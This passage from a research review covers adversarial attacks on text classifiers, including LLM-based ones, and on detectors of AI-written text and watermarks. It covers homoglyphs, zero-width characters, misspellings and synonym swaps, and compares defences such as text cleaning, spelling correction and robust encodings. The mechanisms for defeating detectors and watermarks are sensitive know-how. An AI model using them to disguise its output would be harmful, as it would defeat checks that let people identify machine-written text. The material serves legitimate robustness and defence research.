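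TREPAT avoids the ranking and can change several words with one query, but the simple version needs large edits to succeed. On propaganda it changed more than half the characters, and its texts scored 0.54 for similarity of meaning to the originals, compared with 0.72 for BERT-ATTACK. Two linguists compared a sample of TREPAT's texts with those of the best competing attack. When they had a preference, they judged that TREPAT preserved the meaning better in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. BERT-ATTACK's edits could be jarring, such as when it changed the San Francisco 49ers to the "special francisco 49ers".

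Przybyła and colleagues did not include a character attack in this comparison, but DeepWordBug's earlier query counts suggest how it would have performed. On propaganda it averaged 27 queries, so it could finish on most sentences and would probably still change about a third of the labels. That is about the same as BERT-ATTACK under the limit, so DeepWordBug would no longer be at a twofold disadvantage on that task. On fact-checking it averaged 54 queries, so the limit would stop it on many texts. On news it needed nearly 400, so it would fail almost every time, for the same reason as BERT-ATTACK.

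A budget of 50 queries therefore favours character edits only on short texts. On long ones, any attack that starts by ranking every word is impractical. An attacker could misspell random words instead, but this worked much worse than ranking in experiments by Gao and colleagues.

### Classifiers built on large language models

Most of these results concern BERT and models of similar size, which date from 2018 and 2019. The later BODEGA experiments also include Gemma, a family of open language models that Google released in 2024. Przybyła and colleagues trained versions with two billion and seven billion parameters on the same four tasks. The table shows the share of labels each attack changed when the number of queries was unlimited.

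| Task | DeepWordBug on BERT | DeepWordBug on Gemma 7B | BERT-ATTACK on BERT | BERT-ATTACK on Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | 29% | 18% | 96% | 75% |
| Propaganda | 36% | 12% | 70% | 67% |
| Fact-checking | 53% | 6% | 77% | 85% |
| Rumours | 23% | 12% | 44% | 52% |

The larger model was much harder to fool with misspellings, but not consistently harder to fool with word substitutions. On fact-checking, the success rate of DeepWordBug, which misspells words, fell from 53% on the smaller model to 6% on the larger one, while the rate of BERT-ATTACK, which substitutes words, rose. According to the abstract, modern language models are "often more vulnerable" than smaller ones. This is true when comparing the most successful attack on each model, but not for DeepWordBug.

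DeepWordBug still benefited from decisive words when attacking Gemma 7B. Of the texts the model had correctly identified, DeepWordBug made it miss 29% of the propaganda and 31% of the rumours, but only 3% of the false claims. BERT-ATTACK made it miss 78%, 100% and 80%, respectively.

Word substitution also did better in a later comparison on three other models of about the same size. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) attacked Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. DeepWordBug generally reduced accuracy less than BAE. Both attacks used the same greedy search, so the search method can't explain the difference.

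Choosing among four answers resembles classification, but changing one word in an exam question can change which answer is correct, a problem that matters less for a filter. Some of BAE's advantage may therefore come from questions whose correct answer it changed.

Large models may withstand small character changes because they have learned to interpret the pieces into which subword tokenizers break misspelled words. Dubrovsky and colleagues suggest instead that tokenization absorbs the changes, which is unlikely because it fragments the words. In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (2025), Zhuo, Ning and colleagues shuffled the letters in nearly every word and, in another test, inserted several invisible characters for every visible one. Many large language models still performed well, and the researchers concluded that the models can cope with badly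 fragmented tokens.

Being recent isn't enough to give a model this resilience. Khan and P's fine-tuned version of Laya, built on a newer relative of BERT rather than a large language model, lost most of its correct answers when they put a zero-width space after every character. This did more damage than any sentence they added to the text.

Character edits can still work on large models, although DeepWordBug failed on Gemma. Charmer, which tests far more edits, fooled Llama 2 on nearly all film-review sentences. Large models may tolerate random misspellings but still be vulnerable to one that an attacker has selected after hundreds of queries.

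Large models also remain vulnerable to newer attacks. *SEP-Attack* (2026) prepares its edits on other models and relies on the target having the same weaknesses. It succeeded against a Llama model on 38.7% of news items and 65.0% of Yelp reviews. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses language models to write attacks on other language models that classify text from instructions, without training on labelled examples.

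Small classifiers are still worth attacking because they are accurate and need little computing power. *Q-FAKER* (2025) compared a BERT classifier trained for the task with two seven-billion-parameter language models that were given only instructions. On 1,000 examples from a spam dataset, BERT was 98.4% accurate, Llama 98.1% and Mistral 95.6%. An operator who chooses the small classifier saves computing time without losing accuracy on ordinary messages, but may give up much of the larger models' resistance to misspellings.

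## Detectors of AI-written text

Unlike a toxicity filter, a detector of AI-written text classifies a text by how it was produced, largely regardless of its meaning. No single word makes an essay machine-written, so an attacker usually has no obvious word to disguise, such as the insult in a toxic comment. Much of the research on detectors therefore uses blind attacks, which send no queries to the detector. In these tests, some character edits weaken detection far more than synonyms do, while others have almost no effect.

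### Predictability scores and trained classifiers

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DETECTRL-X*, divide detectors into statistical and neural ones. A statistical detector measures how predictable a text is to a language model and compares the result with a threshold. The basic measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ)]

Here N is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability the language model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their text usually has a lower perplexity than human text. The difference can be small, though. On 200 samples, *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* reports an average of 30.2 for machine text and 40.0 for human text, but the standard deviation among the human texts is 19.3, which means that many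 of them are more predictable than the average machine text.

Newer statistical detectors refine how they measure a text's probability under a language model, partly because an unusual topic can make any text improbable. Fast-DetectGPT compares each token's probability with those of alternative tokens at the same position. Binoculars divides the text's perplexity under one language model by a measure of how improbable a related model's predictions are under the first.

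A neural detector is a classifier, often built on RoBERTa, trained on labelled human and machine texts. Wu and colleagues found neural detectors more accurate overall, but point out that they need a lot of training data and often fail on text unlike it. One such detector, RADAR, was trained in competition with a paraphrasing program that tried to fool it.

### Why broken tokens can push a score either way

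Homoglyphs usually raise perplexity because they break words into pieces to which the language model assigns low probabilities (Creo and Pudasaini, 2024, *SilverSpeak*). Suppose a model gives "heart" a probability of 1/10 as a single token, which is a perplexity of 10. A homoglyph splits the word into three tokens with probabilities of 1/100, 1/1,000 and 1/10. Their product is one in a million, so the perplexity over the three tokens is the cube root of a million, or 100, and the detector scores the word as much more human-like.

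Inserting a zero-width character after every letter can instead lower the text's perplexity. After a few words, the language model can predict the next invisible character almost with certainty. Suppose it gives each invisible character a probability of 0.99 and each letter 0.3. The perplexity is then 1/√(0.99 × 0.3), or about 1.8. The whole word is less likely than before, but perplexity is an average over tokens, and half the tokens are now nearly certain. These probabilities are only illustrative, but an effect like this would explain why some detectors classify text full of zero-width characters as machine-written.

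Broken tokens affect trained classifiers differently because these detectors do not calculate perplexity. Creo and Pudasaini removed the final layer of ArguGPT, a RoBERTa detector for essays, and plotted the vectors that the remaining layers compute for each text. Human and machine texts formed separate clusters. After homoglyphs had replaced 10% of the characters, both kinds of text fell into a third cluster. The final layer was not trained on texts in that region, so it gives nearly all the altered texts the same label. That label depends on which side of the decision boundary the cluster falls, and for ArguGPT it was "human".

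### RAID and SilverSpeak

Most later studies use the RAID benchmark. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) collected more than six million texts from 11 language models in eight domains, including news, recipes and poetry, and tested 12 detectors on them. They assumed that the attacker knows nothing about the detector and can query it only once, with the final submission, so all 11 of their attacks are blind.

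An attacker with no access to the detector can still use other language models. RAID's synonym attack takes its replacements from BERT, and its misspelling attack uses a small version of GPT-2 to choose which words to misspell.

Dugan and colleagues wanted the edits to be inconspicuous, so they set the strength of each attack separately. They made every possible homoglyph substitution and zero-width insertion, since readers would not see them, but only half of the possible synonym swaps and a fifth of the possible misspellings. The table shows how much of the text each attack changes.

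| Attack | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | An invisible character beside every visible one |
| Homoglyphs | Every letter on a list of look-alikes, or roughly two fifths of the letters in English |
| Synonyms | About 21% of the words |
| Misspellings | About 1% of the words |

The last two figures are measurements from *Attacking Only Half the Data*. The misspelling attack changes so little because it uses only common misspellings, which most words in a text don't have.

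At thresholds that falsely flagged 5% of human texts, Binoculars detected 79.6% of unaltered AI texts, 37.7% of those with homoglyphs, 43.5% with synonyms and 78.0% with misspellings. Originality, a commercial detector, fell from 85.0% to 9.3% with homoglyphs but rose to 96.5% with synonyms. Homoglyphs and zero-width characters hardly changed the detection rate of GPTZero, another commercial detector, perhaps because it cleans the text first.

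Zero-width characters produced the most extreme results. Binoculars and two RoBERTa detectors trained on GPT-2's output caught over 99% of the altered AI texts, while a RoBERTa detector trained on ChatGPT's answers caught none. Dugan and colleagues suspected that the attack makes a detector give every text the same label, but left the question to later research. RAID also contains altered human texts, but its published results cover only the AI texts, so readers cannot tell from them whether the detectors that caught over 99% would also label the human texts as AI-written.

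Creo and Pudasaini, who published a month later, altered both human and AI texts. They tested seven detectors on collections of 1,000 texts of each kind, replacing either a random 5% to 20% of the characters or every character that has a homoglyph. They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for classification no better than chance. The average across detectors was 0.64 before the attack, 0.17 with 5% of the characters replaced, and about zero with 20%.

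Under the homoglyph attack, five of the seven detectors, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, increasingly labelled everything "human". The other two, DetectGPT and Ghostbuster, tended to answer "human" when the attack replaced few characters and "machine" when it replaced many. When the attack replaced every character that it could, DetectGPT labelled nearly all the texts machine-written, including the human ones. The same kind of edit can therefore make a detector miss AI text or wrongly flag human text, depending on how many characters it changes.

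### Altering the human texts too

*Attacking Only Half the Data*, published in October 2026, examines this problem much more systematically. It tests nine detectors on two collections of text, each with 1,440 human and 720 AI documents. One collection comes from RAID and the other from DetectRL, an earlier benchmark by some of the researchers behind *DETECTRL-X*. The study applies each attack to both the human and the AI documents.

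To set a detector's threshold, they scored half of the unaltered human documents and took the value that only 1% of them exceeded. They then left the threshold alone and applied it to everything else. For Binoculars on the RAID texts, the results were:

- 6 of the other 720 human documents flagged, or 0.8%
- 531 of the 720 AI documents flagged, or 74%
- 886 of the 1,440 human documents flagged after the insertion of zero-width characters, or 62%

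Keeping the threshold fixed matters because choosing a new one for each attack, as some earlier studies did, removes the false alarms from the results.

In the next table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of AI documents that the detector caught. The number in brackets is the percentage of human documents that it wrongly flagged after the same edit.

| Detector | Unaltered | Zero-width | Homoglyphs | Misspellings | Synonyms |
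|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74 (1) | 80 (62) | 16 (0) | 72 (0) | 30 (0) |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | 69 (1) | 6 (2) | 8 (1) | 65 (0) | 22 (0) |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 XL | 58 (1) | 3 (0) | 23 (13) | 53 (0) | 23 (0) |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 | 38 (1) | 0 (0) | 61 (70) | 33 (0) | 11 (0) |
| Lastde | 41 (1) | 22 (10) | 69 (71) | 34 (1) | 9 (0) |
| Log-likelihood | 21 (1) | 95 (98) | 11 (0) | 19 (1) | 9 (0) |
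| Log-rank | 23 (1) | 79 (81) | 10 (0) | 22 (1) | 9 (0) |
| RADAR | 24 (1) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 22 (1) | 16 (1) |
| RoBERTa | 23 (1) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 21 (1) | 17 (1) |

The last two detectors are trained classifiers, and the rest are statistical. Log-likelihood is the average log-probability in the perplexity formula, log-rank uses each token's position in the model's ranked list of guesses, and Lastde treats the sequence of token probabilities as a time series.

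Altering only the AI texts can hide a detector's failure, and log-likelihood is the clearest example. When the researchers added zero-width characters to both AI and human documents, it flagged 95% of the AI documents, up from 21%, but also 98% of the human ones, so it was detecting the characters and not the author. They also measured its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. This rose from 0.75 to nearly 1 when they altered only the AI texts, but fell to 0.58, not much better than guessing, when they altered both.

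Across both collections, there were 162 combinations of a detector and an attack. In 39 of them, the detector seemed to improve when only the AI text was changed. When the human text was changed too, none of those 39 showed a significant gain, and 93 of the 162 combinations showed a significant loss.

The direction of the error depends on both the scoring formula and the language model. Log-likelihood and the first version of Fast-DetectGPT both use GPT-Neo, but zero-width characters made Log-likelihood flag almost everything and Fast-DetectGPT almost nothing. A likely reason is that Fast-DetectGPT compares each token with the model's predictions, so a token that was certain to appear adds little to the score. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of the human documents with zero-width characters when it used GPT-Neo, but 99.9% when it used its default pair of Falcon models, which are stronger. The Falcon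 models also made it slightly more accurate on unaltered text, so testing accuracy on ordinary text does not reveal this failure.

Zero-width characters also caused false alarms in the second collection. Log-likelihood and log-rank flagged all 1,440 human documents containing them, and Binoculars flagged 31%, half the rate in the first collection. The characters helped AI documents evade Binoculars only in the second collection, where its detection rate fell from 73% to 36% instead of rising as it had in the first.

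The false-alarm rates of 62% and 98% don't apply to ordinary writing, because the attack puts an invisible character beside every visible one, which hardly ever happens by accident. Someone who copies a paragraph from a web page might pick up a few invisible characters, but the experiment did not test so small a number. A detector's operator could also prevent these errors, since simple cleaning restored both the text and the detection rates after attacks with zero-width characters and most homoglyphs, though not after synonym substitution.

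Both collections are also old, with AI texts from models such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The choice of generator affected the detectors more than most attacks did. Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.00 on some of ChatGPT's texts and 0.43 on some of those by MPT, an open model from 2023. Synonym substitution, the most damaging attack in the one-sided test, lowered its AUROC by 0.18. An attacker who can choose the generator may therefore gain more from that choice than from any later edit.

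### Strong and weak character edits

Homoglyphs reduced detection by Binoculars from 74% to 16%, while synonym substitution reduced it to 30%. Misspellings reduced it only to 72%, and a third character-level attack raised it to 80%. The effects of character-level attacks vary so much that testing only homoglyphs would suggest that character edits are more effective than word substitution, while testing only misspellings would suggest that they barely work.

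Much of this spread reflects how many edits each attack makes. Binoculars lost two percentage points when misspellings changed 1% of the words and 44 points when synonyms changed 21%, or about two points for each percent of words changed in both cases. This calculation is rough, because a two-point difference is hard to measure precisely and the effect may not grow in proportion to the number of edits. But it gives no reason to think that one misspelling is weaker than one synonym. Results on the DetectRL texts support this. Binoculars caught 25% of those AI documents after DetectRL's own character attack and 21% after its word attack, a much smaller gap than the one between RAID's misspellings and synonyms.

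Synonyms have the advantage of shifting a detector's score in a predictable direction. A language model writes mostly with likely words, so replacing some of them with less likely ones makes the text look more human. On Binoculars, this moved the scores of AI text more than twice as far towards "human" as those of human text, and it caused practically no false alarms. Trained classifiers were less sensitive. Their AUROC changed only slightly, but at the 1% threshold RADAR's detection rate still fell from 24% to 16%.

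*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* reports an even greater contrast between character and word attacks on another RoBERTa detector. A greedy search that tried BERT's word suggestions and could read the detector's score after each change found no useful substitution in 49 of 50 texts. Homoglyphs in 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, did better, getting 13% of the texts past the detector without any queries. But at the same default threshold the detector also flagged 76.3% of human-written research abstracts, so it was harder to evade than a detector anyone could reasonably use. A greedy search also stops when no single substitution helps, even if several together would.

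It is misleading to credit character-level attacks with needing both few queries and few edits, because the attacks that need the fewest queries are not the ones that need the fewest edits. By a rough estimate, RAID's rules put more than 800 invisible characters or 300 homoglyphs into a text of 1,000 characters, but they send no queries. Charmer needed only 1.5 character edits per film-review sentence, but took roughly 2,000 queries to find them. An attacker who doesn't know where a detector is vulnerable can either query it to find out or make edits throughout the text.

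Creo and Pudasaini briefly tried replacing characters only in the tokens to which a separate language model assigned the highest probability. This would require fewer edits and no queries to the detector. They dropped the method because random replacement already worked and needed less computation.

An attacker who sends no queries also can't find out whether the attack worked. Dugan and colleagues conclude that an unknown detector will be difficult to attack, since each detector is vulnerable to different edits. For example, zero-width characters would hide a text from RADAR but expose it to a detector based on log-likelihood.

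In a more recent study, Wu and colleagues tested detectors in eight languages against a mixture of inserted, replaced and deleted characters and zero-width characters. Binoculars' F1 score, which combines missed AI texts and false alarms into one number, was 75.9 on ordinary text, 53.5 on paraphrased text and 45.6 on text with character edits. The order was the same for Fast-DetectGPT and log-likelihood. Since the tests covered eight languages, this weakness is not limited to English.

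*Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) introduces a statistical detector that compares a text's perplexity before and after shuffling. On RAID's homoglyph texts, it missed 0.6% of the AI documents, while Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT each missed 97.9%. The test altered only the AI texts, so it does not show whether the detector would also flag altered human texts. The log-likelihood detector missed very few AI documents with zero-width characters because it flagged everything, and the new detector's low miss rate could have the same cause.

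### Watermarks

Some detectors look for a signal that the language model's provider put there on purpose. A watermark, in this sense, is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of tokens. The usual scheme works like this:

1. Before the model picks a token, a program computes a key from the previous token.
2. The key divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, in a way that looks random to anyone without the key.
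3. The program raises the scores of the green tokens slightly, so the model picks them more often.
4. The detector later recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens.

If the lists are equal in size, about half the tokens in human text will be green by chance. The detector calculates how far the count G, out of T tokens, exceeds that:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

A text of 100 tokens with 75 green ones has a z of 5, which would almost never happen by chance.

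This detector ignores a text's meaning and how natural it sounds, so an attacker only has to change tokens. *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that character edits do this more efficiently than word substitutions. Replacing one word with a synonym disturbs two tokens, because it changes that word's token and the key for the next one. A homoglyph in the middle of a word typically splits it into three tokens and also changes the key for the token that follows, so it disturbs four.

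A character edit is less than twice as effective as a synonym, even though it disturbs twice as many tokens, because a disturbed token still has an even chance of being green. Suppose an attacker edits 10 of the 100 tokens in the example. With synonyms, the 80 undisturbed tokens contribute 60 green ones and the 20 disturbed tokens about 10 more, so z falls from 5 to 4. With homoglyphs, the text grows to 120 tokens. The 80 undisturbed tokens still contribute 60 green ones and the 40 disturbed tokens about 20, so z falls to 3.65, a drop about 1.35 times as large. Zhang and colleagues measured drops 1.2 and 1.5 times as large in their tests of this kind of watermark, so the simple model is about right.

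They tested five watermarks on text from two language models, OPT and Llama 3. The experiment that compared the kinds of edit used a blind attack, in which the attacker had no access to the detector, didn't know how the watermark worked and picked positions at random. The table shows how often this attack removed the watermark by editing 10% of the tokens.

| Watermark | OPT: synonyms | OPT: character edits | Llama 3: synonyms | Llama 3: character edits |
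|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 2.2% | 22.3% | 13.6% | 22.6% |
| SynthID | 7.1% | 13.7% | 10.6% | 18.2% |
| Unigram | 5.2% | 7.9% | 5.6% | 15.6% |
| DIP | 59.2% | 65.9% | 71.9% | 81.5% |
| Unbias | 56.8% | 67.3% | 74.6% | 77.5% |

KGW is the scheme described above. Character edits succeeded more often than synonym substitution in every row. On the three stronger watermarks, their success rate averaged 16.7%, compared with 7.4% for synonyms. On the two weaker ones, synonyms already worked most of the time, so there was less room for improvement.

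Homoglyphs removed watermarks more often than the other character edits did, particularly when the attacker changed few tokens. This may be because homoglyphs split a word into more pieces than a typo or an inserted character, which usually splits it into only two.

The Unigram watermark uses the same green list for every token, so an edit doesn't change the green list for the next token. A synonym therefore affects one token, while a homoglyph affects three. By the same calculation, character edits should lower the score 1.8 times as much as synonyms. The measured ratios were 1.8 and 2.2.

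An attack counts as successful in this table if it gets the score below the threshold that the watermark's designers recommend. Editing 10% of the tokens weakened the signal only slightly in most texts. The average AUROC was still 0.98 for character edits and 0.99 for synonyms, so an operator who accepted a few more false alarms could recover many of the lost detections. With half the tokens edited, the averages fell to 0.69 and 0.73, and both kinds of attack nearly always succeeded. The main exception was Unigram on Llama 3's text, where character edits removed 83% of the watermarks and synonyms 54%.

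Zhang and colleagues also tried two programs that paraphrase whole sentences. In the same Unigram test, one of them changed about half the tokens and succeeded 86% of the time, slightly more often than the character edits. They nevertheless write that character edits outperformed both programs in every setting. In most other cases, paraphrasing did worse or rewrote almost everything.

The comparison with synonyms may make the character edits look slightly better than they are. The synonym program took words from a general list of related words, apparently without checking whether they fitted the sentence. Fifteen people rated the overall quality of the texts from 0 to 3. The unedited watermarked texts scored 2.63, paraphrases 2.48, character edits 2.24 and synonym texts 1.26. A more careful word attack would produce more readable text, but each substitution would still disturb only two tokens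 under KGW.

The score of 2.24 also shows that readers noticed the character edits. The edits include ordinary typos, and the homoglyphs in Zhang and colleagues' examples are letters with visible accents, such as "š" for "s", although the paper calls the edits visually imperceptible. True homoglyphs, such as the Cyrillic letters in RAID, should break up the tokens in the same way without any visible change.

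## Text cleaning, spelling correction and retraining

An operator can undo many character edits by cleaning the text before the classifier processes it, a step researchers call sanitisation. Cleaning replaces homoglyphs and removes zero-width characters but leaves typos and synonyms unchanged. A spelling corrector or a more robust model can help with typos, while word substitutions are harder to defend against.

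### Cleaning one sentence

Suppose an attacker edits the phrase "a special place in my heart" in four ways. The attacker puts a zero-width space inside "special", swaps the "a" in "place" for its Cyrillic look-alike, writes "my" in full-width letters and misspells "heart". The cleaning program in *Attacking Only Half the Data* works in three steps:

1. It deletes zero-width characters.
2. It replaces each look-alike with the letter it imitates, using a table of pairs.
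3. It applies NFKC, a Unicode normalisation rule that turns variant forms of a character into the standard one and merges a letter with its combining accent where a single code point exists for both.

| Stage | "special" | "place" | "my" | "heart" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the attack | Contains a zero-width space | Contains a Cyrillic letter | Full-width letters | herat |
| After step 1 | special | Contains a Cyrillic letter | Full-width letters | herat |
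| After step 2 | special | place | Full-width letters | herat |
| After step 3 | special | place | my | herat |

NFKC can't replace the other two steps, because it leaves both the Cyrillic letter and the zero-width space alone.

Each cleaning step can also damage ordinary text. Persian uses an invisible character to separate a prefix from its verb without a visible gap, and deleting it misspells the word. Some emoji, such as families, are several emoji connected by zero-width joiners, and removing the joiners splits them into separate emoji. NFKC normalization turns "10²" into "102".

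Replacing look-alike letters is riskiest in languages that use the alphabet being replaced. The Russian word "сон" ("sleep") would become two Latin letters followed by a Cyrillic one, so cleaning would corrupt unaltered text in the same way as a homoglyph attack. Khan and P avoid this in one of their two cleaning programs by replacing Cyrillic look-alikes only inside Latin words. That program also deletes zero-width spaces but not joiners. It didn't change their classifier's accuracy on 566 unaltered items, 120 of them in languages other than English. However, it misses joiners inserted by an attacker and words written entirely in look-alikes.

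### How much cleaning restored

*Attacking Only Half the Data* applied the three steps to its altered English texts and ran the nine detectors again with the same thresholds. Cleaning restored 97% of the texts with zero-width characters to their exact originals. The other 3% differed only because NFKC also changed characters that were in the originals. All nine detectors returned to their normal detection rates, and the log-likelihood detector wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, down from 98%.

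Cleaning restored only 31% of the homoglyph texts exactly. The attack uses two look-alikes for capital "I", and the table of pairs contained only one of them. A few wrong letters made little difference to the detectors, however, which caught between 86% and 104% as many AI texts as they had before the attack. (The 104% belongs to RADAR, which caught only 24% of unaltered AI texts, so a handful of extra detections is enough to exceed 100%.)

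Cleaning did not restore any of the texts in which words had been replaced with synonyms. It did not correct misspellings either, but these had changed so little of the text that they barely reduced detection.

An operator might instead try to remove an attacker's word choices by paraphrasing every text before classifying it. The same study tested this with Fast-DetectGPT on 100 human and 100 AI documents, making five paraphrases of each. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 on unaltered text. Paraphrasing overwrites the wording that the detector relies on, so it harms detection more than many attacks do. A classifier that depends on meaning, such as a toxicity filter, might be less affected, but the experiment didn't include one.

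The study compared the table of 47 look-alike pairs with Unicode's full list of confusable characters, in which 1,861 entries map to an ASCII character.

| Measure | 47 pairs | Full list |
|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs reversed in RAID texts | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Homoglyphs reversed in DetectRL texts | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Detection of cleaned RAID homoglyph texts, relative to unaltered texts | 86–104% | 80–105% |
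| Unaltered RAID documents changed | 2.8% | 15.3% |
| Detectors with more false alarms on unaltered human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The short table did better on RAID mainly because it damaged the text less. Unicode's list is meant for testing whether two strings, such as two user names, could be mistaken for each other. For that purpose it doesn't matter which letter represents a group of look-alikes, so a fake capital "I" is replaced with a lowercase "l".

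But the short table had an advantage, because it covers the characters that RAID's attack uses. On DetectRL, whose attack draws on a wider set, it missed more than a third of the homoglyphs, and detection recovered to only 16–91% of its normal level. The study attributes the incomplete recovery to the word replacements that DetectRL's homoglyph attack also makes, but the gaps in the table probably contributed. A short table therefore works better when the operator already knows which characters to expect.

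*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, also from October 2026, tested two of the steps separately. NFKC alone left the success rate of the paper's homoglyph attack unchanged at 41%, while replacing common look-alikes with Latin letters cut it to 2%. An operator who relies on NFKC alone therefore has no protection against true homoglyphs.

### A spelling corrector in front of the classifier

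Pruthi and colleagues defend against typos with a neural network that predicts the intended word before the text reaches the classifier. The network receives each word as its first letter, its last letter and the unordered letters in between, and uses the surrounding words to predict the correct spelling. "Heart" and "herat" both become "h", "t" and the set "a, e, r", so swapping two interior letters doesn't change the input. Adding or deleting a letter does change it, and the network then has to rely on context.

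The corrector was trained on film reviews with random typos. If it doesn't recognise a word, it can leave the word unchanged, replace it with a neutral word such as "a", or pass it to a second corrector with a larger vocabulary.

One well-chosen edit of any type reduced a BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the corrector raised it to 75%. The next table shows results for three types of edit separately and compares the corrector with adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked examples.

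| One edit per review | Accuracy with corrector | Accuracy with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two letters | 88.3% | 69.2% |
| Delete a letter | 81.1% | 63.6% |
| Add a letter | 78.0% | 50.0% |

The order fits the design, with swaps doing almost no harm and additions the most.

A corrector that recognises more words doesn't always protect better. An attacker looks for any misspelling that leads to a wrong answer, so it also matters how many different outputs the corrector can produce. Pruthi and colleagues call this sensitivity:

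sensitivity = average of (number of distinct outputs / number of misspelled versions)

If 100 misspelled versions of a sentence lead to only four different outputs, the sensitivity is 0.04 and the attacker has four chances instead of 100. The second corrector has the lowest error rate, 6.9% of words compared with 10.6% for the neutral word. Yet other researchers who later needed the most robust version as a baseline chose the neutral word. The neutral word discards information but gives the attacker fewer outputs to choose from.

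Khan and colleagues used a simpler corrector in their German hate-speech study. They trained a network to give similarly spelled words similar vectors, then replaced each unfamiliar word in a post with the nearest word from the training vocabulary if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. The success rate of their character attack fell from 73.1% to 9.5% on one collection and from 93.5% to 5.3% on the other. The method assumes that every correctly spelled word occurs in the training data. In the first collection, many correctly spelled words did not, and the corrector garbled some posts.

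### Grouping words that share a typo

A spelling corrector can guess wrong, and testing every possible misspelling to find its mistakes is impractical. To avoid guessing the exact word, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, sort the 100,000 most common English words into groups and show the classifier only the most common word in each group. For example, a typo can turn either "at" or "aunt" into "aut". If the two words share a group, the typo makes no difference, but the classifier can no longer tell them apart.

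The grouping has to balance two aims. Stability is high when all the typos of a word lead to the same group, and fidelity is high when common words stay in separate groups. Jones and colleagues combine them into a score:

Φ = γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability

With γ set to 0.3, the program starts with every word in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger raises Φ most, stopping when no merger would raise it. A misspelling that could come from several words goes to the group of the most common one. A string that isn't a typo of any known word becomes a blank.

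This lets researchers check every attack of a given kind. Jones and colleagues let the attacker make one edit in every word, which gives more than 431 million versions of "the movie was miserable". Most of these versions lead to the same few sequences of groups, so the researchers can run the classifier on every sequence and know whether any version changes the answer. For 66% of film-review sentences, all permitted typos lead to the same sequence, so none can change the classifier's answer.

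The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, all with BERT.

| Defence | Unaltered text | Attacked text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| Training on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% |
| Corrector of Pruthi and colleagues | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| Robust encodings | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The gap is probably wider than it looks, because the 71.3% holds against every permitted attack, while the other figures come from a limited search that may have missed some successful attacks. But the encodings lower accuracy on ordinary text by ten percentage points, which few operators would accept for a filter that mostly handles legitimate messages.

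### Lifting one restriction

The guarantee covers only the typos that Jones and colleagues permit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list five restrictions on the attacker in the tests of both defences, and ran Charmer with each one lifted in turn. The table shows Charmer's success rate on film-review sentences.

| Restriction lifted | Corrector | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
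| Use only lowercase English letters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| Leave the first character of a word alone | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Leave the last character alone | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| Leave words of under four characters alone | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| Edit each word only once | 74.09% | 5.46% |

With all five restrictions lifted, Charmer succeeded every time against both defences. Against the corrector, it averaged 1.28 edits per sentence, slightly fewer than the 1.47 it needed against undefended BERT.

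The 0.96% result confirms that robust encodings work as intended. The jump to 98.09% probably occurs because they replace unknown strings with blanks. A word containing a dollar sign isn't a permitted typo of any word, so an attacker can add one to remove the word from the classifier's input while keeping it readable to people. Inserting a space has a similar effect.

The restrictions were based on psychologists' finding that people read jumbled words easily if the first and last letters stay in place. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that readers can follow a sentence even if one word in it is hard to recognise. Attackers also have no reason to follow the restrictions, and inserting spaces and punctuation is among the simplest edits to make.

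An operator could extend the defence by deleting punctuation inside words before grouping them, though this would distort words such as "can't". The experiment didn't test this combination, so it shows that these two defences fail outside their limits, but not how well a broader one would work.

### Retraining on attacked examples

The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes two ways to train a model to resist typos. One changes a particular model's training objective to penalise sensitivity to small changes, and the other trains a general-purpose model on attacked examples.

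Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on film reviews while attacking it, either with Charmer or with a word-level attack called TextGrad. They then measured the success rates of Charmer, limited to a single edit, and TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered text | Character attack | Word attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| With character attacks | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
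| With word attacks | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Training against one kind of attack did not protect against the other. Training against character attacks gave more protection for a smaller loss of accuracy, which suggests that typos are easier to train against than word substitutions. The comparison is uneven, though, because the character attack could make only one edit, while the word attack could replace many words. With its normal limit of ten edits, Charmer would presumably succeed on more than 20.3% of the sentences.

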